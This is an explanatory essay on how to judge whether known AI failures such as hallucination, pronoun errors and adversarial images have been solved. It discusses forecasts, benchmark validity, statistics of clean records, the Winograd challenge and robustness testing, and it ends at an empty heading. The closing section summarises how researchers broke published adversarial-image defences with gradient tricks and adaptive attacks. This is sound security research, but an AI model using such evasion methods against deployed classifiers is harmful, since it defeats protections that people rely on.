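# How to tell whether a known AI failure, such as hallucination, has been solved

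## What it means to call a failure solved

A failure mode is an error that an AI system makes repeatedly, under conditions that someone can describe. The best known today is hallucination, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) makes a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the document it should be based on. Other failure modes are older or occur in other kinds of system. For example, some programs cannot work out whom a pronoun refers to, and some image classifiers misread a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice.

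Newer AI systems no longer make many of the errors that older ones made. But people often disagree about whether a particular error is gone, because developers announce fixes that later turn out to be partial, and critics keep citing failures that no current system shows. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "solved" to mean several different things, usually without saying which.

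### A forecast and a bet

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that the hallucinations of large language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He didn't specify a threshold in the forecast. Crovitz recounts the replies in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of language models, answered that he had already offered Suleyman $25,000 and heard nothing. Marcus, who was hardly a neutral source, later said that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20% of the time.

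Even with the 20% figure, the forecast is hard to score, because the error rate depends on which questions are asked. A model that errs on one in five obscure birthdays may err on one in a thousand European capitals, so a supporter and an opponent of the forecast could each choose questions that suit them. If "largely eliminated" meant that people could stop checking answers, the forecast failed. *Why language models hallucinate*, a September 2025 OpenAI paper, describes hallucinations as "still present in the latest models".

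Marcus's next wager was much more specific. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the result, and each task is limited to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The fifth task is to write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases", a fault that had already embarrassed lawyers in court. Another is to write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality "without obvious hallucinations".

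"Any" and "obvious" set very different standards, and the two men did not say how many documents a system must produce for either task. They gave a number for only one task, converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A footnote to that task suggests 20 papers and 20 successes.

The judges have not ruled, and the deadline is still a year away. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus expected no single system to manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted that prediction as correct and doubted whether any system had managed even one. This tally is a year old and comes from only one of the parties.

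Most public arguments use much looser terms than these. In August 2023 the linguist Emily Bender called hallucination unfixable in an Associated Press story by Matt O'Brien about experts who doubted that the problem would ever disappear. Someone then opened a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money: *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* The question's author did not define "fixed" and promised to decide at the end of 2025. At one point traders put the chance at 8%. Traders have a reason to want the term defined before they bet, and one asked how a sister question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, would resolve if hardly any everyday user could produce a hallucination but experts using hostile prompts still could.

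### Five senses of "solved"

At least five conditions go by the name.

1. The original examples now pass. A system gives right answers to the questions that made the failure known.
2. New examples of the same kind pass. Someone writes fresh questions that the developer has never seen, and the system handles those too.
3. The failure rate is below a level that is tolerable for a stated use.
4. The failure stays away when someone searches for it, with time, skill and a motive to find it.
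5. Users no longer meet the failure in ordinary practice.

In an invented example, a railway company runs a chatbot that sometimes makes up trains. A newspaper prints twenty questions that the chatbot answered with made-up trains. The company's engineers train it on the correct answers, check that it now gets all twenty right, and announce that they have fixed the problem. Their check doesn't show whether the chatbot still makes up trains when asked other questions.

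A passengers' group then writes 200 new questions about other stations, and the chatbot invents a train in 24 of its answers. That is 12%, or 120 times the one in a thousand that the company had said it would tolerate. A retired signalman spends an afternoon testing the chatbot and finds that public holidays and villages with two stations confuse it. When he combines the two in one question, it invents a train half the time. Ordinary passengers mostly ask easier questions, but 3% of their enquiries still get a wrong answer. At 5,000 enquiries a day, that means 150 wrong answers, some of which leave people waiting for trains that do not exist.

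The five conditions are not cumulative, so a system can meet a later one without meeting all the earlier ones. Users may stop encountering a failure because they have learned to avoid the questions that trigger it, even though the system has not changed. If the company connects the chatbot to the live timetable, the product is fixed but the underlying model is as prone to invention as before. Whether that counts as a solution depends on whether the original complaint was about the model or the service. The chatbot could also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, whenever it is asked about trains. It would then pass every test for invented trains but be useless. A claim that errors have fallen therefore needs to be accompanied by a figure for how many questions the system still answers correctly.

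None of the five senses is the one true meaning of "solved". A low failure rate in ordinary use would be enough for a railway's chatbot, because the railway has little reason to fear that passengers will try to make it invent departures. But people will search for ways around a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, so a low failure rate among ordinary users is weak evidence that it works. The evidence has to fit the sense in which someone claims the failure is solved. Suleyman's 20%, if Marcus reported it correctly, was a tolerance with no specified use. The legal-brief task specifies a use and a tolerance of zero, but not a number of briefs.

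### What a benchmark score can support

Developers who report a falling error rate usually take it from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A GSM8K score shows how well a system answers those word problems, but people usually want to know how well it reasons. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability or failure the test is meant to measure.

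Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large, awkward ones. Similarly, if every question in a hallucination test is about a famous person, a good result may not carry over to obscure people, about whom models are more likely to guess.

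*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks from psychology. Tests of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). If two hallucination benchmarks rank the same ten models in opposite orders, at least one of them is measuring something else, or "hallucination" covers two failures that need separate names. If a hallucination benchmark ranks models exactly as a general knowledge quiz does, it may just be measuring general knowledge.

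Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024, by keyword and with the help of a language model. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete tasks from real life.

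Of the papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without them, a reader cannot tell an improvement from luck. On a test of 200 questions, for example, a fall in the error rate from 6% to 4% means 8 wrong answers instead of 12, and two equally good systems could easily differ by that much.

The review's percentages are best read as rough estimates of academic practice up to 2024. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which are often the ones a developer cites when it announces a fix.

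Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith, because training data comes largely from the public internet, and so do many benchmarks. They add that a popular benchmark can also shape the field more slowly, as researchers keep the techniques that raise its score and drop the ones that don't. Over the years, the field's methods come to fit one set of questions, even if no model has trained on them. In both cases, the test no longer supplies new examples, so passing it is weaker evidence that the failure has been solved. The usual precautions are to keep some questions unpublished or to generate new ones by a procedure each time the test is run.

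A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation does not show that the failure has been solved, because the same systems may still fail on many harder questions of the same kind.

A test can also make a failure look less solved than it is, because some of the errors that remain at high scores come from faults in the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called τ-bench, in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering) handles customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, and the agents they compared had markedly higher accuracy on the remaining 26.

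### How much a clean record proves

Finding no hallucinations in 300 test questions is far from enough to show that a system's hallucination rate is zero or close to it.

Let p be the true failure rate, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single answer is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. The convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

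(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. We can call the result the zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible, at the 95% level, with seeing no failures in n trials. For 300 answers with no failures, the bound is about 1%.

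| Clean trials, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The first row matches the mathematical task in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which uses 20 papers. A program that converts all 20 proofs correctly might still fail on one proof in eight. Both men may find that acceptable, since they wanted evidence of an ability and were not certifying a product. But 20 correct conversions would be a poor basis for telling mathematicians that they don't need to check the program's work.

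The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate. A system with 300 clean answers may well have a true failure rate far below 1%, but the test cannot show it. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The bound also holds only for questions like those in the test. Three hundred clean answers about large cities don't limit the failure rate for questions about villages, and the formula doesn't account for the difference. The same reasoning, with miles in place of answers, limits what test drives can establish about driverless cars.

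The third row of the table helps to explain why disputes over solved failures go on for so long. A service that gives a billion answers a day, with a hallucination in 0.1% of them, gives a million false answers a day, or nearly twelve every second. If it has 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day, the chance that a given user gets through a month of 300 questions without a hallucination is 0.999^300, or about 74%. Some 74 million people could then truthfully report that they had not met the problem all month. The other 26 million would have met it at least once, and a critic could collect thousands of fresh examples in a morning. These users and the critic would all be describing the same system, but their experiences would not show whether 0.1% is low enough, because that depends on what the answers are for.

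### The same question asked again

A failure rate is an average over many answers, and it can hide how the failures are distributed. Most language models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Why language models hallucinate* opens with an example in which an open-source model was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date, and gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

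Rabanser and colleagues built a measure for this kind of variation. They ran each task five times and noted whether the agent succeeded. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can be very different in use. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other passes three of five runs on every task and scores 0.04. (With so few runs, chance inflates the score, and an agent with exactly a 60% probability of success on every task would average about 0.23.) The first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, but this doesn't work for the second, which may fail on any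 task. With a 60% chance of success on each attempt, the second agent will succeed at least once in five attempts on 99% of tasks, so it can look excellent in a demonstration, but it will succeed all five times on only 8%. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies the same request, under the same policy, in the other two.

They applied the measure to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models were tested on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. Results still varied from run to run because of factors such as hardware rounding and server load. Outcome consistency was low across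 all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

The paper's wider index, which also covers steadiness under changed conditions and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved moderately over two years on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Some parts of the index improved noticeably, including calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are a narrow base for judging AI agents in general. The version published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so consistency figures taken from the preprint may be wrong.

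A system that is always right is also always consistent, so one could object that consistency needs no separate study. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but answer that current agents are far from it. Outcome consistency also has a limit, because it measures only whether success is stable, not whether the answer is. The model that gave three wrong birthdays failed every time, so its outcome consistency on those three runs is a perfect 1, even though the changing dates are the clearest sign that it was guessing.

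Variation between runs makes the most natural test of a claimed fix, trying the famous example, unreliable. If a prompt still triggers the failure one time in five, four out of five people who try it once will see nothing wrong, and neither will about a third of those who try it five times. A critic's screenshot is also limited evidence, because it shows that the failure can happen but not whether it happens on every run or on one in ten thousand.

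Repeating questions does not make up for having too few of them, either. If a system tends to fail on particular questions and get the others right, asking 60 questions five times each does not give 300 independent trials. In the extreme case, where the system always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, 300 answers without a failure provide no more information than 60, and the zero-failure upper bound on the failure rate is close to 5%.

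## The Winograd Schema Challenge

In his 1972 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd used this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", the word is taken to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what readers know about councils, protests and violence.

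In 2011, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed testing machine understanding with Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences where changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. Programs were still very poor at interpreting such sentences. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, is the fullest statement of the idea. Their best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. A program is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks between the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

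Levesque and colleagues offered the test as an alternative to Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. A chatbot can dodge a question in conversation with a joke, whereas their test makes it choose between a trophy and a suitcase. They argued by elimination that the choice required common sense. A trick based on word order, such as always picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both sentences and so is wrong for one of them. They also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association, such as one where a racecar overtakes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together. They called the remaining pairs "Google-proof", meaning that statistics from a huge collection of text would not help much. They thought the only method left was to know that an object fails to fit when it is too big or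 its container is too small, but this argument fails if there is a method they hadn't thought of.

### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reported the results in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The first round had 60 pronoun questions, mostly from existing books and other texts, and only systems that did well would go on to a second round of true Winograd schemas. Winning required at least 90% in both rounds. Four teams entered six systems. The best got 35 of the 60 questions right, or 58%, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. Random guessing on 60 two-way questions would do at least as well about one time in eight. No system reached the second round, and the sponsor later withdrew.

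*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most entrants had programmed in the particular facts that the published examples required. Their systems could handle those examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models changed this within three years. A language model can estimate how probable a sentence is, so researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and took the more probable version as the answer. In 2018 this method scored 63.7% on the standard set of 273 questions. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% with a model he had trained further on pronoun problems. By November the record was 90.1%. People had scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another.

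Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who set the record, were among those who doubted what it meant. In *WinoGrande*, they suspected that the models were exploiting statistical giveaways that the question writers had missed. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 new sentences, in pairs, and had other workers check them, which left 53,000. They then used a language model to turn most of these questions into lists of numbers and trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of them. The researchers removed questions that the classifiers usually got right, because these probably contained giveaways, and repeated the process. One pair they removed was about two climbers, one who managed only beginners' walls and one who climbed advanced ones. A program could match "weak" to the unflattering description and "strong" to the flattering one without knowing anything about climbing.

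On the 12,282 questions that remained, people scored 94.0% and the best model scored 79.1%. This was the same model that scored 90.1% on the original 273 questions after training on WinoGrande. The dataset was built to show that models were overrated, but it also provided the training data they needed to pass the older test.

By 2021 a model had already scored 91.3% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues found flaws in the filtered questions. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the program has to say which of them had "terrible nerves". By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had lost their partner sentence, while Sakaguchi and colleagues had put the figure at about a third.

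### Two tests for shortcuts

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues had already raised doubts about the original questions in 2018. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, they examined whether rising scores reflected real progress, and identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A system could choose the roof just because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

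Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for giveaways that human readers might miss. They removed part of each sentence and asked the model to choose anyway. The trophy sentence becomes "because it is too large", which no person could answer. If a model still beats 50% over many fragments, it must be using something other than the situation described. They tested a retrained version of the model that set the 2019 record. The retrained model scored 89.7% on the full sentences and 64.9% on the fragments. On WinoGrande fragments it scored only 53.1%, which suggests that the filtering had removed most of the giveaways. The model also got both versions of the trophy question right from fragments, possibly because it had memorised an example that appears widely online.

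Shortcuts therefore explain only part of the score, because a model that gets 65% from fragments alone needs something more to reach 90%.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models with paired scoring, which gives a point only if the model gets both sentences of a pair right. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and a program understands 60 of them and tosses a coin for each sentence in the other 40. It gets 120 sentences right by understanding and, on average, 40 more by luck, so its ordinary score is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Two coin tosses are both right only one time in four, so under paired scoring the program gets 60 points for the pairs it understands and, on average, 10 for the rest, or 70%. A program that guesses every answer drops from 50% to 25%. One that always names the first thing mentioned drops from 50% to zero, because that answer is right for exactly one sentence in every pair.

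Paired scoring lowered the model's score from 89.7% to 79.4%. A system that used no shortcuts and made mistakes at random would have dropped from the same starting score to about 80.5%, so the drop is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the fragments are.

Elazar and colleagues also used a reworded version of the task to test models that had not been fine-tuned on WinoGrande. The best model got 57.6% of the original pairs right but 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance. They concluded that fine-tuned models had learned most of what they needed from the training questions, and that training on thousands of pronoun puzzles is a poor way to acquire general common sense. This conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2019 and 2020, but it fits GPT-3 less well. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original set in 2020 without any fine-tuning, although its training text included some of the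 questions.

### What the proponents concluded

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, as did Kocijan and Gary Marcus. They accepted that machines had largely overcome the test in its original form. They had wanted questions that were easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common sense, and they judged that they had achieved only the first two.

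Kocijan and colleagues thought the challenge had failed as a test of common sense mainly because its designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, as people seem to. Language models trained on enormous amounts of text became very good at working out what pronouns refer to, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that the same models could reason consistently about everyday situations. They also thought the questions covered too little. Only one schema involved reasoning about what somebody else believes, and none had a pronoun that refers to something unmentioned, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home."

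"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" gives less evidence that machines still lacked common sense than that the challenge had been beaten. It cites nonsensical answers from language models, garbled speech transcription, and systems that chose the right referent but couldn't identify the right explanation for it. These were fair examples in 2022, but they are little evidence about models released since.

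### Moving the goalposts

Some people see this as a familiar pattern. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes the complaint that whenever a machine passes the accepted test of intelligence, people decide the test was inadequate and invent a harder one. The same happened with chess and translation. The paper also gives the usual reply, that revised tests reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is.

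The charge has some merit here. The 2012 paper said that a program would have to "figure out what is going on" to do better than guessing. When programs later did much better than guessing, two of the paper's three authors decided that this wasn't enough.

However, the main objections came before the success. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Davis in a letter that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student would crack it, and Kocijan later more or less did. Trichelair and colleagues published their criticism when the best scores were still far below 90%. The designers did not deny that the machines had passed, but they stopped treating success at resolving pronouns as evidence of common sense. The results on sentence fragments gave them a good reason to.

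Other critics are more open to the charge. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a benchmark can show whether a system gives correct answers but not whether it used general intelligence to find them. This may be true, but it applies equally to every benchmark, so no score could ever be evidence that a machine is intelligent. Critics who take this view can't consistently treat low scores as evidence that machines lack intelligence. The fairest way to replace a beaten test is to settle the new questions and the scoring before any machine has tried them.

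### Walking to the car wash

Current models still make some mistakes with pronouns. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could tell if "they" meant one person or several. GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when it did not open the online context and 84% when it did, though it may have opened the context for the harder cases. But most of the argument about common sense is now about practical advice.

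In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Four chat assistants all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the right answer is ambiguous evidence too. A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it is biased towards that answer. To distinguish these, they ask a second question without the hidden condition, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

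Li and colleagues used the logic of the Winograd pair to build CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. Human raters decided which pairs to keep. The researchers decided in advance on the rule for including questions, though they later relaxed one threshold, for how natural the wording sounded. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch before giving it to any model. They tested ten models, four of which appear in the table. For models available only through their developers, they used July 2026 versions.

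| | Right when the condition applies | Right when it is removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column and ranks first of the ten models, but it ranks fourth on the average because it often applies a condition that isn't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters, whose score is inflated because the questions were chosen based on the raters' agreement. All ten models did worse when the condition was removed. Models also still make the car-wash mistake on some questions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

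*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Each of its 1,145 questions includes something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed, so this score doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Models often failed even though they could give the relevant facts when asked more plainly.

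Wu and colleagues also found that changing only the prompt closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues found a reason to be careful about such fixes. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering, the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8% on a looser set of 500. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction hardly changed its answers where the hidden condition applied, but where the condition was absent, the model wrongly acted as if it applied about five percentage points more often.

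## Image classifiers and adversarial images

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the classifier's label. The right label stays the same, whereas in a Winograd pair, changing one word changes the right answer.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They could make it give a photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which moves a brightness value by one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

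Researchers have proposed many defences since then. Most failed soon after publication, although their designers had usually tested them and the results had looked convincing.

### Measuring the worst case

Anyone who claims that a classifier resists adversarial images must first state the threat model, which is what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the most studied threat model, the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label, has full access to it (including the numbers it learned in training), and may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. Most of the tests described here use CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and horses. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

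Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each one:

robust accuracy = average over all test pictures x of min [f(x′) = y], where the minimum covers every x′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those in x.

Here f(x′) is the label the classifier gives to the altered picture, and y is the correct label. The bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, so a picture counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one x′. With ε = 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

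Nobody can calculate this by trying every x′. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, and each can take up to 17 settings within eight steps of the original, so the number of allowed versions has about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead search by calculating the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would grow or shrink if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moving every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. They bring any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, then repeat these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

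A search for adversarial images may find nothing because there are none or because the search was poor, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A defence that makes adversarial images harder to find without removing them will get a very high measured score.

### Defences that spoiled the search

Defensive distillation is an early example. Its designers trained a classifier and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training picture (say, 80% a seven and 20% a one). They then trained a second classifier of the same size to reproduce those probabilities. The defence cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The effect seemed to depend on temperature, a training setting that evens out the probabilities. On handwritten digits, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at temperature 1, 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. In July 2016,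 Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against a second kind of attack.

That was more evidence than many claimed fixes have. But in the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and made the classifier give the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of the digits. In a longer paper, they raised this to 100% and explained the earlier results. The second classifier had learned to produce raw scores about a hundred times larger to compensate for the high temperature in training. When the temperature was set back to 1 for use, these scores gave probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, which left the old attacks with no direction to move in. When Carlini and Wagner used an attack that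 avoided the rounding, temperature did not affect how much they had to change a picture.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Each was said, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on making the gradient missing, random or useless, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. If a defence included a step with no gradient, they ran that step as designed but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. If a defence altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

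The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, in which the designers attack the training pictures and train the classifier to label the results correctly. The better known defence, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, still classified 47% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which was consistent with their modest claim.

Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Almost no papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, though they did report every defence they chose. All but one of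 the design teams replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

The table shows four of the broken defences. Athalye and colleagues broke the first three, and Tramèr and colleagues broke k-winners-take-all.

| Defence | Why the original test looked good | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding brightness in coarse steps, with adversarial training | The designers' attack coped badly with the steps | 80% | 30% |
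| Resizing and padding the picture at random | The attack covered only a few random patterns, as the designers thought a fuller one impossible to compute | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | The designers thought it too hard to attack through the cleaning stage | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | The attack ran for only 20 to 40 steps and followed a misleading gradient | 50.0% | 0.16% |

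The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which signals are strongest, so a gradient calculated for one picture is useless for a slightly different one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The defence had made adversarial training less effective than it would have been alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds pictures that fool the classifier, the classifier doesn't learn to resist them.

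Many designers had fallen short because they reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Another of the thirteen defences was a detector that, according to its designers, caught 71.4% of adversarial images. It added random noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted unusually. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until their scores, with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

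Attacks on published defences often took little time to develop. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* describes one that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, which was typical. Because a designer has to show that no attack works, a single successful one is enough to refute the defence. By early 2025, later studies had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

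### Rules for a convincing test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned these failures into rules for testing. The first is to state a precise threat model, since otherwise nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false. Critics must also keep to that threat model. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes of up to eight brightness steps, fooling it with a change of twenty may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

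Designers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try as hard as they can to break it themselves. Running standard attacks isn't enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks to other defences.

A few sanity checks can reveal a faulty attack:

- Many small steps should fool the classifier more often than one large step.
- Allowing larger changes should fool it more often, and allowing unlimited changes should fool it every time.
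- An attacker with full access should do better than one without.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference, or the search had not finished.

The brightness-recoding defence in the table had already failed the check on access. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against an attack with full access, but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different classifier. A working attack with full access should have lowered accuracy more than those pictures did.

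Passing the checks doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised researchers who had begun to treat a similar list of five warning signs as a conclusive test. Some defences hide the gradient without showing any of the signs. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole list.

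Robust accuracy also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the pictures and a second fools it on the other half. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The correct figure is zero, because an attacker can try both on every picture.

The last rule is to publish the code and the trained classifier. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them. Only four of those nine had complete public code, whereas all thirteen of the 2020 defences had code that was public or available on request. But old code often stops working. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers with public code for a variety of defences, and could run the defences from only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

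Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but this may be changing. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tried broke 21% of the research defences in their collection without help, and that agent is now long out of date.

### What a certificate proves

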